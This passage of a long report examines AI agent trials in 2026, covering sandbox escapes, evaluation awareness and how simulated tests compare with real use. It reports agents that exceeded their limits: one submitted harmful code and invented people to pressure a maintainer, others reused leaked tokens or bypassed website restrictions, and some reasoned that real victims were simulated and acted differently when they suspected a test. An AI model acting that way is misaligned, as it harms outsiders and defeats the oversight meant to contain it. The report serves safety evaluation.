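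In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that several cases came close, and that alert people did more to prevent harm than any technical barrier.

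One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI reports that Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly available. A fresh sandbox for each run doesn't keep runs independent if agents can store things on the open internet.

AISI took three days to notice the activity, and is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

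### Claude on live websites

In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, this time on live websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. Some of the sites were government sites, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). Anthropic ended live web access for its internal evaluations and said it would improve its monitoring and report on its models' behaviour more often.

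An unwanted form is usually much less serious than a stolen database, but whoever receives it may have to deal with it, and an agent can submit a great many. The disclosure also matters because it includes internal use, where sealing off evaluations would not prevent the same thing from happening again.

### What stopped, and what has resumed

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

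OpenAI introduced its new safeguards partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because of its conclusion on 7 August about Astra's hacking ability. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra was not involved in the break-in. A different model from the same family took part in the later activity inside OpenAI's own network.

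The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company announced the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that in mid-August a significant number of research jobs involving the model were still waiting for more secure environments. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to test its safeguards.

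A similar, smaller incident followed. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models because an agent that should have been offline had reached the internet and connected to an outside chatbot, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to a configuration error. After July, OpenAI had removed many of the connections that agents might misuse but kept some for logging, measurement and identity checks. When OpenAI tested its own defences, it found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining connections.

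OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had strengthened containment and resumed training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, but that the models no longer have internet access during training. That restriction was still in place when OpenAI published its rules on 18 November, according to 日本時事新聞.

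Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July but did not follow OpenAI in pausing training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent behaviour that might require a pause. The models involved in the break-ins were running without their usual safeguards, so the incidents don't directly contradict this view. But they make it less reassuring, because guardrails offer no protection in trials where they are switched off. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

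On 28 July, the day it discovered its own incident, AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Where it played a part | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the barrier | OpenAI in July: unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared | Fewer shared services, and a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first |
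| Wrong configuration | Irregular's environments; OpenAI in September | An automatic check for open connections before each run |
| Access granted on purpose | UK AISI; Claude on live websites | Saved copies of websites, or a written reason for every live connection |
| Unsolvable task | ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks; some UK AISI runs with faulty prompts; some of Irregular's exercises, where Claude could not reach its target | Proof that each task has a permitted solution, and a way for the agent to give up |
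| Late detection | OpenAI: 54 days after the first unintended internet access; Anthropic: about seven months for the January incident; UK AISI: three days | Live monitoring, and staff who have the authority to stop a run |

Most of the incidents have more than one cause. An agent needs a way out of the sandbox, which a flaw, a wrong setting or a deliberate choice can provide. An unsolvable task makes the agent more likely to look for one. Late detection lets it do more before anyone intervenes.

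Only the July break-out at OpenAI required agents to defeat a barrier that was working as its designers intended. In Irregular's environments and at UK AISI, a stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because the connection was already open. A company with a limited budget should therefore check connections and watch runs before buying more elaborate isolation. Both are fairly cheap, and one or the other would probably have prevented or shortened every break-in described here.

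Attributing an incident to a single cause can also lead to the wrong remedy. OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July and restarted the tests with the same unsolved tasks and without the monitors that read the agents' reasoning. The agents found another way out within about a day.

### Successful tests or a source of danger

UK AISI views its own incident more favourably, saying that it exists to uncover this sort of behaviour before more capable models are widely available, and that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. Developers have also learned useful lessons. Anthropic has added to its pre-release checks a hacking exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution. It had never tried one before, and might not have thought of it otherwise. OpenAI is rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping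 safely.

The weakness in this view is that the trials did not reveal the behaviour by themselves. Hugging Face announced an intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts only because of OpenAI's disclosure, about six months after the January break-in. At UK AISI, the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the evaluation. A trial is worth running because the organisation learns about an agent while bearing the consequences itself. In these cases outsiders bore some of the consequences without being asked.

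The less favourable view is that trials without safeguards have themselves become a main source of risk. UK AISI partly accepts this, warning that harm may come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public models. OpenAI found in tests after the incident that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Removing these could multiply the probability of failure by 100. Containment would then have to cut the possible damage to a hundredth to keep expected harm the same, which a sandbox with an open internet connection can't do.

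It is harder to show that such trials are a *main* source of risk compared with everything else people do with AI. Anthropic found incidents in its own testing and training records because those were mostly where it looked. The known damage is also limited, although the companies whose data Claude took may disagree. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's note to clients, argued that two disclosures in nine days did not amount to an industry pattern but did show that the risk was real. UK AISI's incident, the fourth Claude break-in and the autumn disclosures have since made the case for a pattern considerably stronger.

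The less favourable view seems right about trials that combine weakened safeguards with a route to the outside world. Sealed and monitored trials are not necessarily as dangerous. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July and believed it was sealed, so an organisation can't establish that its own trial is safe just by calling it sealed. It should treat any run without safeguards as one of its riskiest uses of AI and secure it at least as well as its live systems.

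The invoice company has less to worry about because it would use a released model with its safeguards on, and nobody would tell the agent to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four break-ins unlikely in ordinary use. But Claude worked around websites' restrictions during Anthropic's internal use as well as in tests, so the company shouldn't assume that an agent will stay within a limit just because its task is harmless.

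## Whether agents behave the same in a trial and in real use

If the invoice agent pays 3,000 copied invoices in a trial without exceeding its instructions, the company still needs to know whether it will keep to its limits when the money is real. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this kind of question significantly harder than testing ability, because testers have to find out what a model will do when it gets a chance to misbehave. A trial can show that an agent is able to do a task, but an agent that obeys its limits there may be doing so only because it is in a trial.

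### How awareness of a test can bias the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested. It can bias a trial in either direction. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes the people and systems around it are simulated may behave worse, because nobody seems to be at risk. Researchers at UK AISI measure this second belief separately and call it simulation awareness.

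To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an agent breaks its limits in 10% of the runs it believes are real, 2% of the runs where it suspects its conduct is being tested, and 30% of the runs where it thinks everything is simulated.

| What the agent believes during the trial | Violations in the trial | Compared with 10% in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Half the runs are real, half are tests of its conduct | 6% | Too low |
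| Half the runs are real, half are simulations | 20% | Too high |
| 30% are real, 50% are tests of its conduct, 20% are simulations | 10% | Correct by coincidence |

The company sees only the middle column, so it can't tell which row it is in unless it also measures what the agent believed.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model suspects a test is to search its written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Testers can also ask the model after a run what the exercise was for, but the question itself may prompt the suspicion. The two methods can give very different results. In simulated hacking challenges, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked about the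 purpose afterwards, it identified such a test 45% of the time.

A third method is to have a model sort transcripts into tests and real use. This measures whether the model can tell them apart, but not whether it does so while working on a task. UK AISI examined both in tests of four models working as coding assistants inside an AI company, published in April 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 remarked on testing unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could distinguish tests from real use when asked. The institute was looking for sabotage of safety research and confirmed none. However, those two models often refused to work on the research at all, and when they refused they had little opportunity to sabotage it.

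Developers can also use interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that such tools found suspicion of being tested that the model did not write down in about 29% of Mythos Preview's behavioural test transcripts. A more recent measure counts only transcripts where the suspicion seems to have affected the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These tools can misread a model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

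### UK AISI's replay of its July incident

In August UK AISI could not explain why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent had called the people it targeted "personas". If it sincerely and reasonably thought they were fictional, its conduct would be weak evidence of how it treats people it believes are real.

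Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the worst run. Long-running agents periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real.

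The researchers started two kinds of run from each version of the summary. In some, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the responses to its actions. In others, they instead asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test. They did the first kind of run 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model. Nothing in the replays reached the internet.

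With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that said the maintainers were out of scope and told the model not to attack them, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

So a direct order worked far better than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion, but it still failed 12% of the time. The order was in the agent's own summary. An organisation would normally put it in the main instructions, where it might carry more weight, but an explicit ban there had not been reliable in the original trial either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the faulty prompt put the intended route off limits in ten of Mythos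 5's runs, and the model tried to attack that route in seven of them.

#### The gap between words and conduct

Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models and found that six frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would hurt real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

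An organisation therefore can't find out how an agent will behave by asking it. Asking the invoice agent whether it would ever pay an unapproved supplier tests whether it knows the rule. To test whether it follows the rule, the company has to give it an unpaid invoice from an unapproved supplier and a reason to hurry.

Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all the ones they saw favoured the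 view that the maintainer was simulated.

Mythos 5 used these arguments most. The researchers questioned it after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. As its attack progressed, its answers more often described the maintainer as simulated, even though the new evidence mostly suggested that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive is to complete the assigned task. Their evidence for the cause is indirect because they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

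### Anthropic's replays of its own incidents

In September, Anthropic published similar experiments on the break-ins from Irregular's test environments and also found that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence to suit its task. When separate copies of the model saw each of the incident's tool results in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its steps.

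Hints that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions, as in UK AISI's replays. At one decision point, added evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet was real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. One unambiguous line stating that it had reached a live public system stopped it from continuing by the original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

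How recently Mythos 5 had read its limits also affected its behavior. Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task and counted how often the model stopped.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before its next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

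In a trial made up of short tasks, the agent has always read its limits recently, so it may look more obedient than it will be several hours into a working day. The invoice company should make some of its trial sessions as long as real ones and have its software repeat the payment rules to the agent before each payment. However, the replays began in the middle of an attack, and an agent doing routine work may not lose track of its limits so quickly.

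Other Claude models responded to different information. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference; the model acted against it in 67% of replays instead of 69%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read information. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic's internal research model had kept looking for targets after the evaluation software shut down the one it was assigned. In replays from that point, Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and it used the command within four turns every time.

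These differences affect how to fix bad conduct found in a trial. Clearer permissions might be enough for Opus 4.7, and adding a way to give up might be enough for the research model. For Mythos 5, both sets of replays suggest that an organisation should rely on a barrier.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) similarly scrutinised the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. It was published on 23 October, the same day as UK AISI's findings, and the two organisations had shared results as they worked. According to XenoSpectrum's comparison of the two investigations, Anthropic considered the attack on the software project about as serious as the worst of its own incidents, but somewhat closer to the assigned task because the model had tried permitted methods first. XenoSpectrum also reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but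 that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If that holds more widely, a monitor has to catch the first step, because the agent is unlikely to stop later.

### Attack rates across 100 simulated challenges

A replay of one incident can't show whether the behaviour is common, so Järviniemi and colleagues had an AI system simulate 100 different hacking challenges. Each gave the agent a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

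| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
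| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it had met obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if doing so were easier. A more capable model with the same attitude might also get past the obstacles, and attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra. Opus 4.8's score may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of working memory.

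The table also shows that testing before release missed a difference between two models. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's conduct as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often in these challenges.

Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in less than 10%. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models. Astra may have done so partly because it correctly believed that nobody was at risk. The attacks were still outside the permitted scope, and an agent that breaks rules whenever it thinks nothing is real is unsafe if it is ever wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was in July.

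### Better training or better detection of tests

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in both organisations' simulations, but the organisations disagree about how much of the improvement came from training. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models. When it added more alignment training, biased reasoning also fell on a test not used in training. Anthropic thinks this may explain some of the improvement.

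UK AISI does not rule that out, but it can't confidently separate the effects of better training from those of better test detection. Mythos 5 rarely wrote that it might be in an alignment test, whereas the newer Claude models wrote this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this partly explains Opus 5.5's clean record in the replays, since models that noticed a test generally didn't attack.

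Training on many examples of good conduct might teach a model to respect limits, to recognise scenarios that test them, or some of each. Anthropic changed the training in an experiment and saw an effect, which is stronger evidence than a trend across models. But a model might also notice that Anthropic's test of biased reasoning is a test.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In UK AISI's 100 challenges, the rate for the same two newer models was 1% or less. The scenarios and definitions differed, so neither figure is wrong. But a buyer would think the problem was almost solved after reading only UK AISI's figures, and not after reading only Anthropic's. The finding that Mythos 5 is the worst of the Claude models is much more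 reliable than any single percentage.

To resolve the disagreement, researchers would have to measure how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behavior that stays the same, and complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affects its choices without estimating the direction or size of the effect. A model could detect every test and the results would still be reliable, provided it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

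Test results can be roughly corrected for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but the correction isn't very reliable. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs overall, and suspicion kept it from misbehaving in 43% of them, the rate in the remaining runs would be about 1.8%. The rate in a tempting real situation could be far higher, because models may be most suspicious of the scenarios that tempt them most, and the unsuspicious runs would then be mainly the less tempting ones.

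One experiment suggests that simulated tests detect real differences between models. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and it misbehaved severely in simulation. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. If the simulated setting alone caused the misconduct, the models should have behaved more alike. The experiment can't show how well the production models would behave outside a simulation, because they might have been better at noticing that they were being tested.

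### Conduct in tests compared with real traffic

The best way to measure whether agents behave the same in trials and in ordinary use would be to count the same violations by the same model in both. Few such comparisons have been published. UK AISI's July trial allows an approximate one, because its agents were on the live internet and the institute later tested two of the same models in simulation.

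| Model | Live runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders | Simulated runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) | 7% |

The simulation gave higher rates than the live count for both models but ranked them in the same order. The rates aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't show that simulations exaggerate by a factor of two or three. The simulated agents started after a series of failures, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere, while the live agents faced real obstacles. The live count also includes less serious actions. The July trial was still a test of hacking, so it doesn't show how either model behaves in an office.

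OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol reports a simulation awareness rate of 0.76% in internal traffic, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. This means models sometimes treat real work as a simulation. If the invoice agent did so at the same rate, it would think about 15 of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices were fake. Most of those payments would probably still be correct, but if the agent is careless when it thinks nothing is real, the mistakes could be expensive.

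The figure also shows why testers shouldn't dismiss bad conduct just because the model said it was in a simulation. Suppose a company runs 100 trial sessions and 100,000 real ones, and the agent calls its surroundings simulated in 24% of the trials and 0.76% of the real sessions. Then 24 of these remarks come from trials and 760 from real use. Such a remark is therefore weak evidence that a session is a test, and the same beliefs will influence some of the agent's real actions.

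Problems also go undetected in tests and appear in use, as OpenAI found with its long-running model and Anthropic with Mythos Preview. Neither company published comparable problem rates for testing and real use. An organisation that wants to measure the difference for its own agent will have to log violations in both settings, using the same definition.

### Trials without safeguards

Many of the worst results come from models running without the safeguards that customers get, so these results may overstate the danger of released products. The Record reported that UK AISI urged readers to interpret its July incident "with caution and nuance".

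There is good evidence that safeguards would have made a large difference. Anthropic tested its current protections on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters in Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. OpenAI's models were also far less likely to attack outsiders when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. People using a public product for ordinary work should therefore expect an attack rate far below 60%.

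However, AISI switched safeguards off to learn what Astra attempts when nothing intervenes, which a filter that stops every attempt would hide. Tests with and without safeguards are both useful, and an organisation that tests only the complete product will not know how much it depends on its safeguards. If an agent attempts something harmful in 5% of risky tasks and the safeguards stop 95% of those attempts, about one task in 400 ends in harm. If an attacker or a faulty setting disables the safeguards, the rate rises to one in 20.

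Some customers also use models that are set up more like the ones tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Mythos 5 ships without Fable 5's filters. The trials without safeguards are therefore a more relevant warning for its vetted users.

Järviniemi and colleagues also say that their findings come from hacking challenges and may not apply to other tasks. One example hints that the gap between what models say and what they do extends beyond hacking. Anthropic mentions a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but the simulation is closer to the invoice company's work than an attack on a network is.

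### Interpreting a clean or a bad trial

If an agent behaves well in a trial, that is evidence of good conduct only if it had a chance to misbehave, could have succeeded and did not suspect a test. An agent that crosses a limit in a trial has shown that it will do so under some conditions, and the organisation then has to find out whether those conditions can occur in real use. Further runs can help to separate the possible explanations for either result.

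| Result | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | The agent respects its limits | Compare with closely supervised real work |
| No violations | It suspected a test of its conduct | Search its reasoning, ask it afterwards, and rerun with material copied from real work |
| No violations | It met obstacles or expected to fail | Read its reasons for stopping, and make the forbidden action easy |
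| No violations | It refused the task | Count refusals separately |
| Violations | It ignores limits | State the limit clearly just before the action and rerun |
| Violations | It thought nothing was real | Check whether the evidence supported that belief, and make the environment more realistic |
| Violations | It had no permitted way to finish | Add a way to give up and rerun |

None of these checks is conclusive. A model can treat a task as a test without writing that down, and a more realistic environment may still contain clues that it is a test. If the problem disappears when the trial is rerun with clearer limits, the agent depends on those limits being clear, and the organisation has to provide them every time in real use.

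Misconduct in a trial should usually count for more than a clean result. If the invoice agent pays an unapproved supplier in 2 of 300 trial runs, the company knows this can happen, even if the agent wrote that the supplier was fictional. If the agent makes no such payment in 300 runs, the company still doesn't know what it would do in a longer session, under a different kind of pressure or when it doesn't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes that it is in one.

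A company may still be able to use an agent that misbehaved in a trial if it removes the opportunity for that misconduct. For example, an agent that paid unapproved suppliers can draft payments for an employee to send. The company can also set its bank account to pay only approved suppliers, which blocks any other payment whether or not the agent distinguishes a trial from real use.

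## Whether task performance in simulation predicts results in real work

An agent can keep to every limit in a trial and still do the job badly once the work is real. Suppose the invoice agent handles 98% of the copied invoices correctly. There are five common reasons why it might do worse on live ones:

- The trial's tasks are cleaner. Last year's records include orders and corrections that staff eventually tracked down, while a live invoice may refer to an order that nobody has entered yet.
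- The people are missing or unusually helpful. A simulated supplier answers every question at once and in full, but a real one may reply a week later and answer half of them.
- Mistakes have no consequences. A simulated supplier won't stop deliveries over a late payment unless somebody programmed it to.
- A program grades the work. It can check the amount and the account, but it may miss a payment reference that the supplier can't match to anything.
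- The run is short. If the agent damages a supplier's record in the first week, the harm may not appear until the sixth.

Evaluation awareness can also distort the score, but these problems would remain even if the agent never suspected a test. Some of them can lower the score, since a strict grader may reject good work and an agent in a trial may have nobody to ask for help.

### A simulated shop and several real ones

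Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs both simulated and real businesses, which allows a rough comparison. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent has $500 and a simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Andon Labs drew on experience with its real machines to make this version messier than the first. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and the ten best models each averaged more than $7,000.

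Older models could fail badly. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run on the first version of the benchmark that lasted about 18 simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, couldn't stock the machine and tried to close the business.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop at a loss, and employees talked it into selling goods well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools and more machines in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery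 times before it made an offer.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price instead of part of it. The manager would still have scored well on a test that counted only discounts.

Some failures were ones that few designers would think to simulate. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage.

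The real shop was easier to run than the simulated one in that people stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agent from bad deals, while the simulated agents got no help. But it was harder in that many customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, which ordinary shoppers would probably try less often.

#### The Stockholm café

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, a café in Stockholm and a budget of $21,000. Human staff served the customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported on 12 May that the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. Mona arranged the electricity, the permits for outdoor seating and the job advertisements. It also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee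 suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its working memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost track of its deliveries in simulation a year earlier, so simulations may be able to reveal this type of mistake in advance.

Three days after Landymore's article, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave the opposite verdict in its headline. A café's first weeks are a poor guide because they include setup costs and, probably, visitors who come once out of curiosity. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café was still not making a profit in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost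 at least as much as the café took in. Without a similar café run by a person for comparison, nobody can tell how much of this poor performance the agent caused.

#### Fifteen new businesses

The most recent evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents invent and run real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

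| Test | Setting | Length | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated | One year | GPT-6 Astra (best score) | $500 grew to an average of $15,515 |
| Project Vend, second phase | Real, with human help | Several months | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Stockholm café | Real, with human staff | Seven months by November | Gemini, then GPT | No profit |
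| Make Me a Million-Bench | Real | 77 hours | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | All 15 businesses lost money |

An Astra model came first in both the simulation and the newest real test, but this is weak evidence that the simulation ranks models correctly, because GPT-6.2 Astra won the real test by doing very little. It made no sales, spent about $65 per business on advertising and lost $89 per business on average. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business, mostly because it advertised heavily. An employer who wanted an agent to build a business might well prefer Fable.

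The results also don't show how much Vending-Bench 2 overstates agents' performance in real business. The simulated agent has a year and starts with a machine that people already buy from. The real agents had just over three days to think of a product and find customers, and few human founders would make a profit that quickly. The comparison supports only the more limited conclusion that skill at buying stock and setting prices doesn't guarantee that an agent can find customers.

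### Software that passes its tests

In software, researchers have compared automatic grading with expert review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 past problems from public software projects. An agent writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and a program runs tests to check whether it works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

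About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted by the project's maintainers. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. On average, the share of all patches that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

METR reached this figure after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. It also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore set 68% as the maximum score, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been about 35 points, and part of it would have reflected disagreement among reviewers rather than the quality of the agents' work.

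The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a rejected patch. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is best treated as a finding about models of that time. The method will stay useful for longer. For example, the invoice company could mix invoices processed by the agent with others processed by staff and have its accountant review them all without knowing who processed each one.

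Automatic graders also fail some correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in such benchmarks often come from one particular fix, so they can reject a correct solution that works differently. An organisation measuring its grader's accuracy should have people check a sample of the failures as well as the passes.

### Real users and simulated ones

The largest drop in performance between a test and use by people comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. The researchers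 also gave the same problems to the chatbots alone and to AI systems that played the patients.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Member of the public using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group and were worse at naming conditions.

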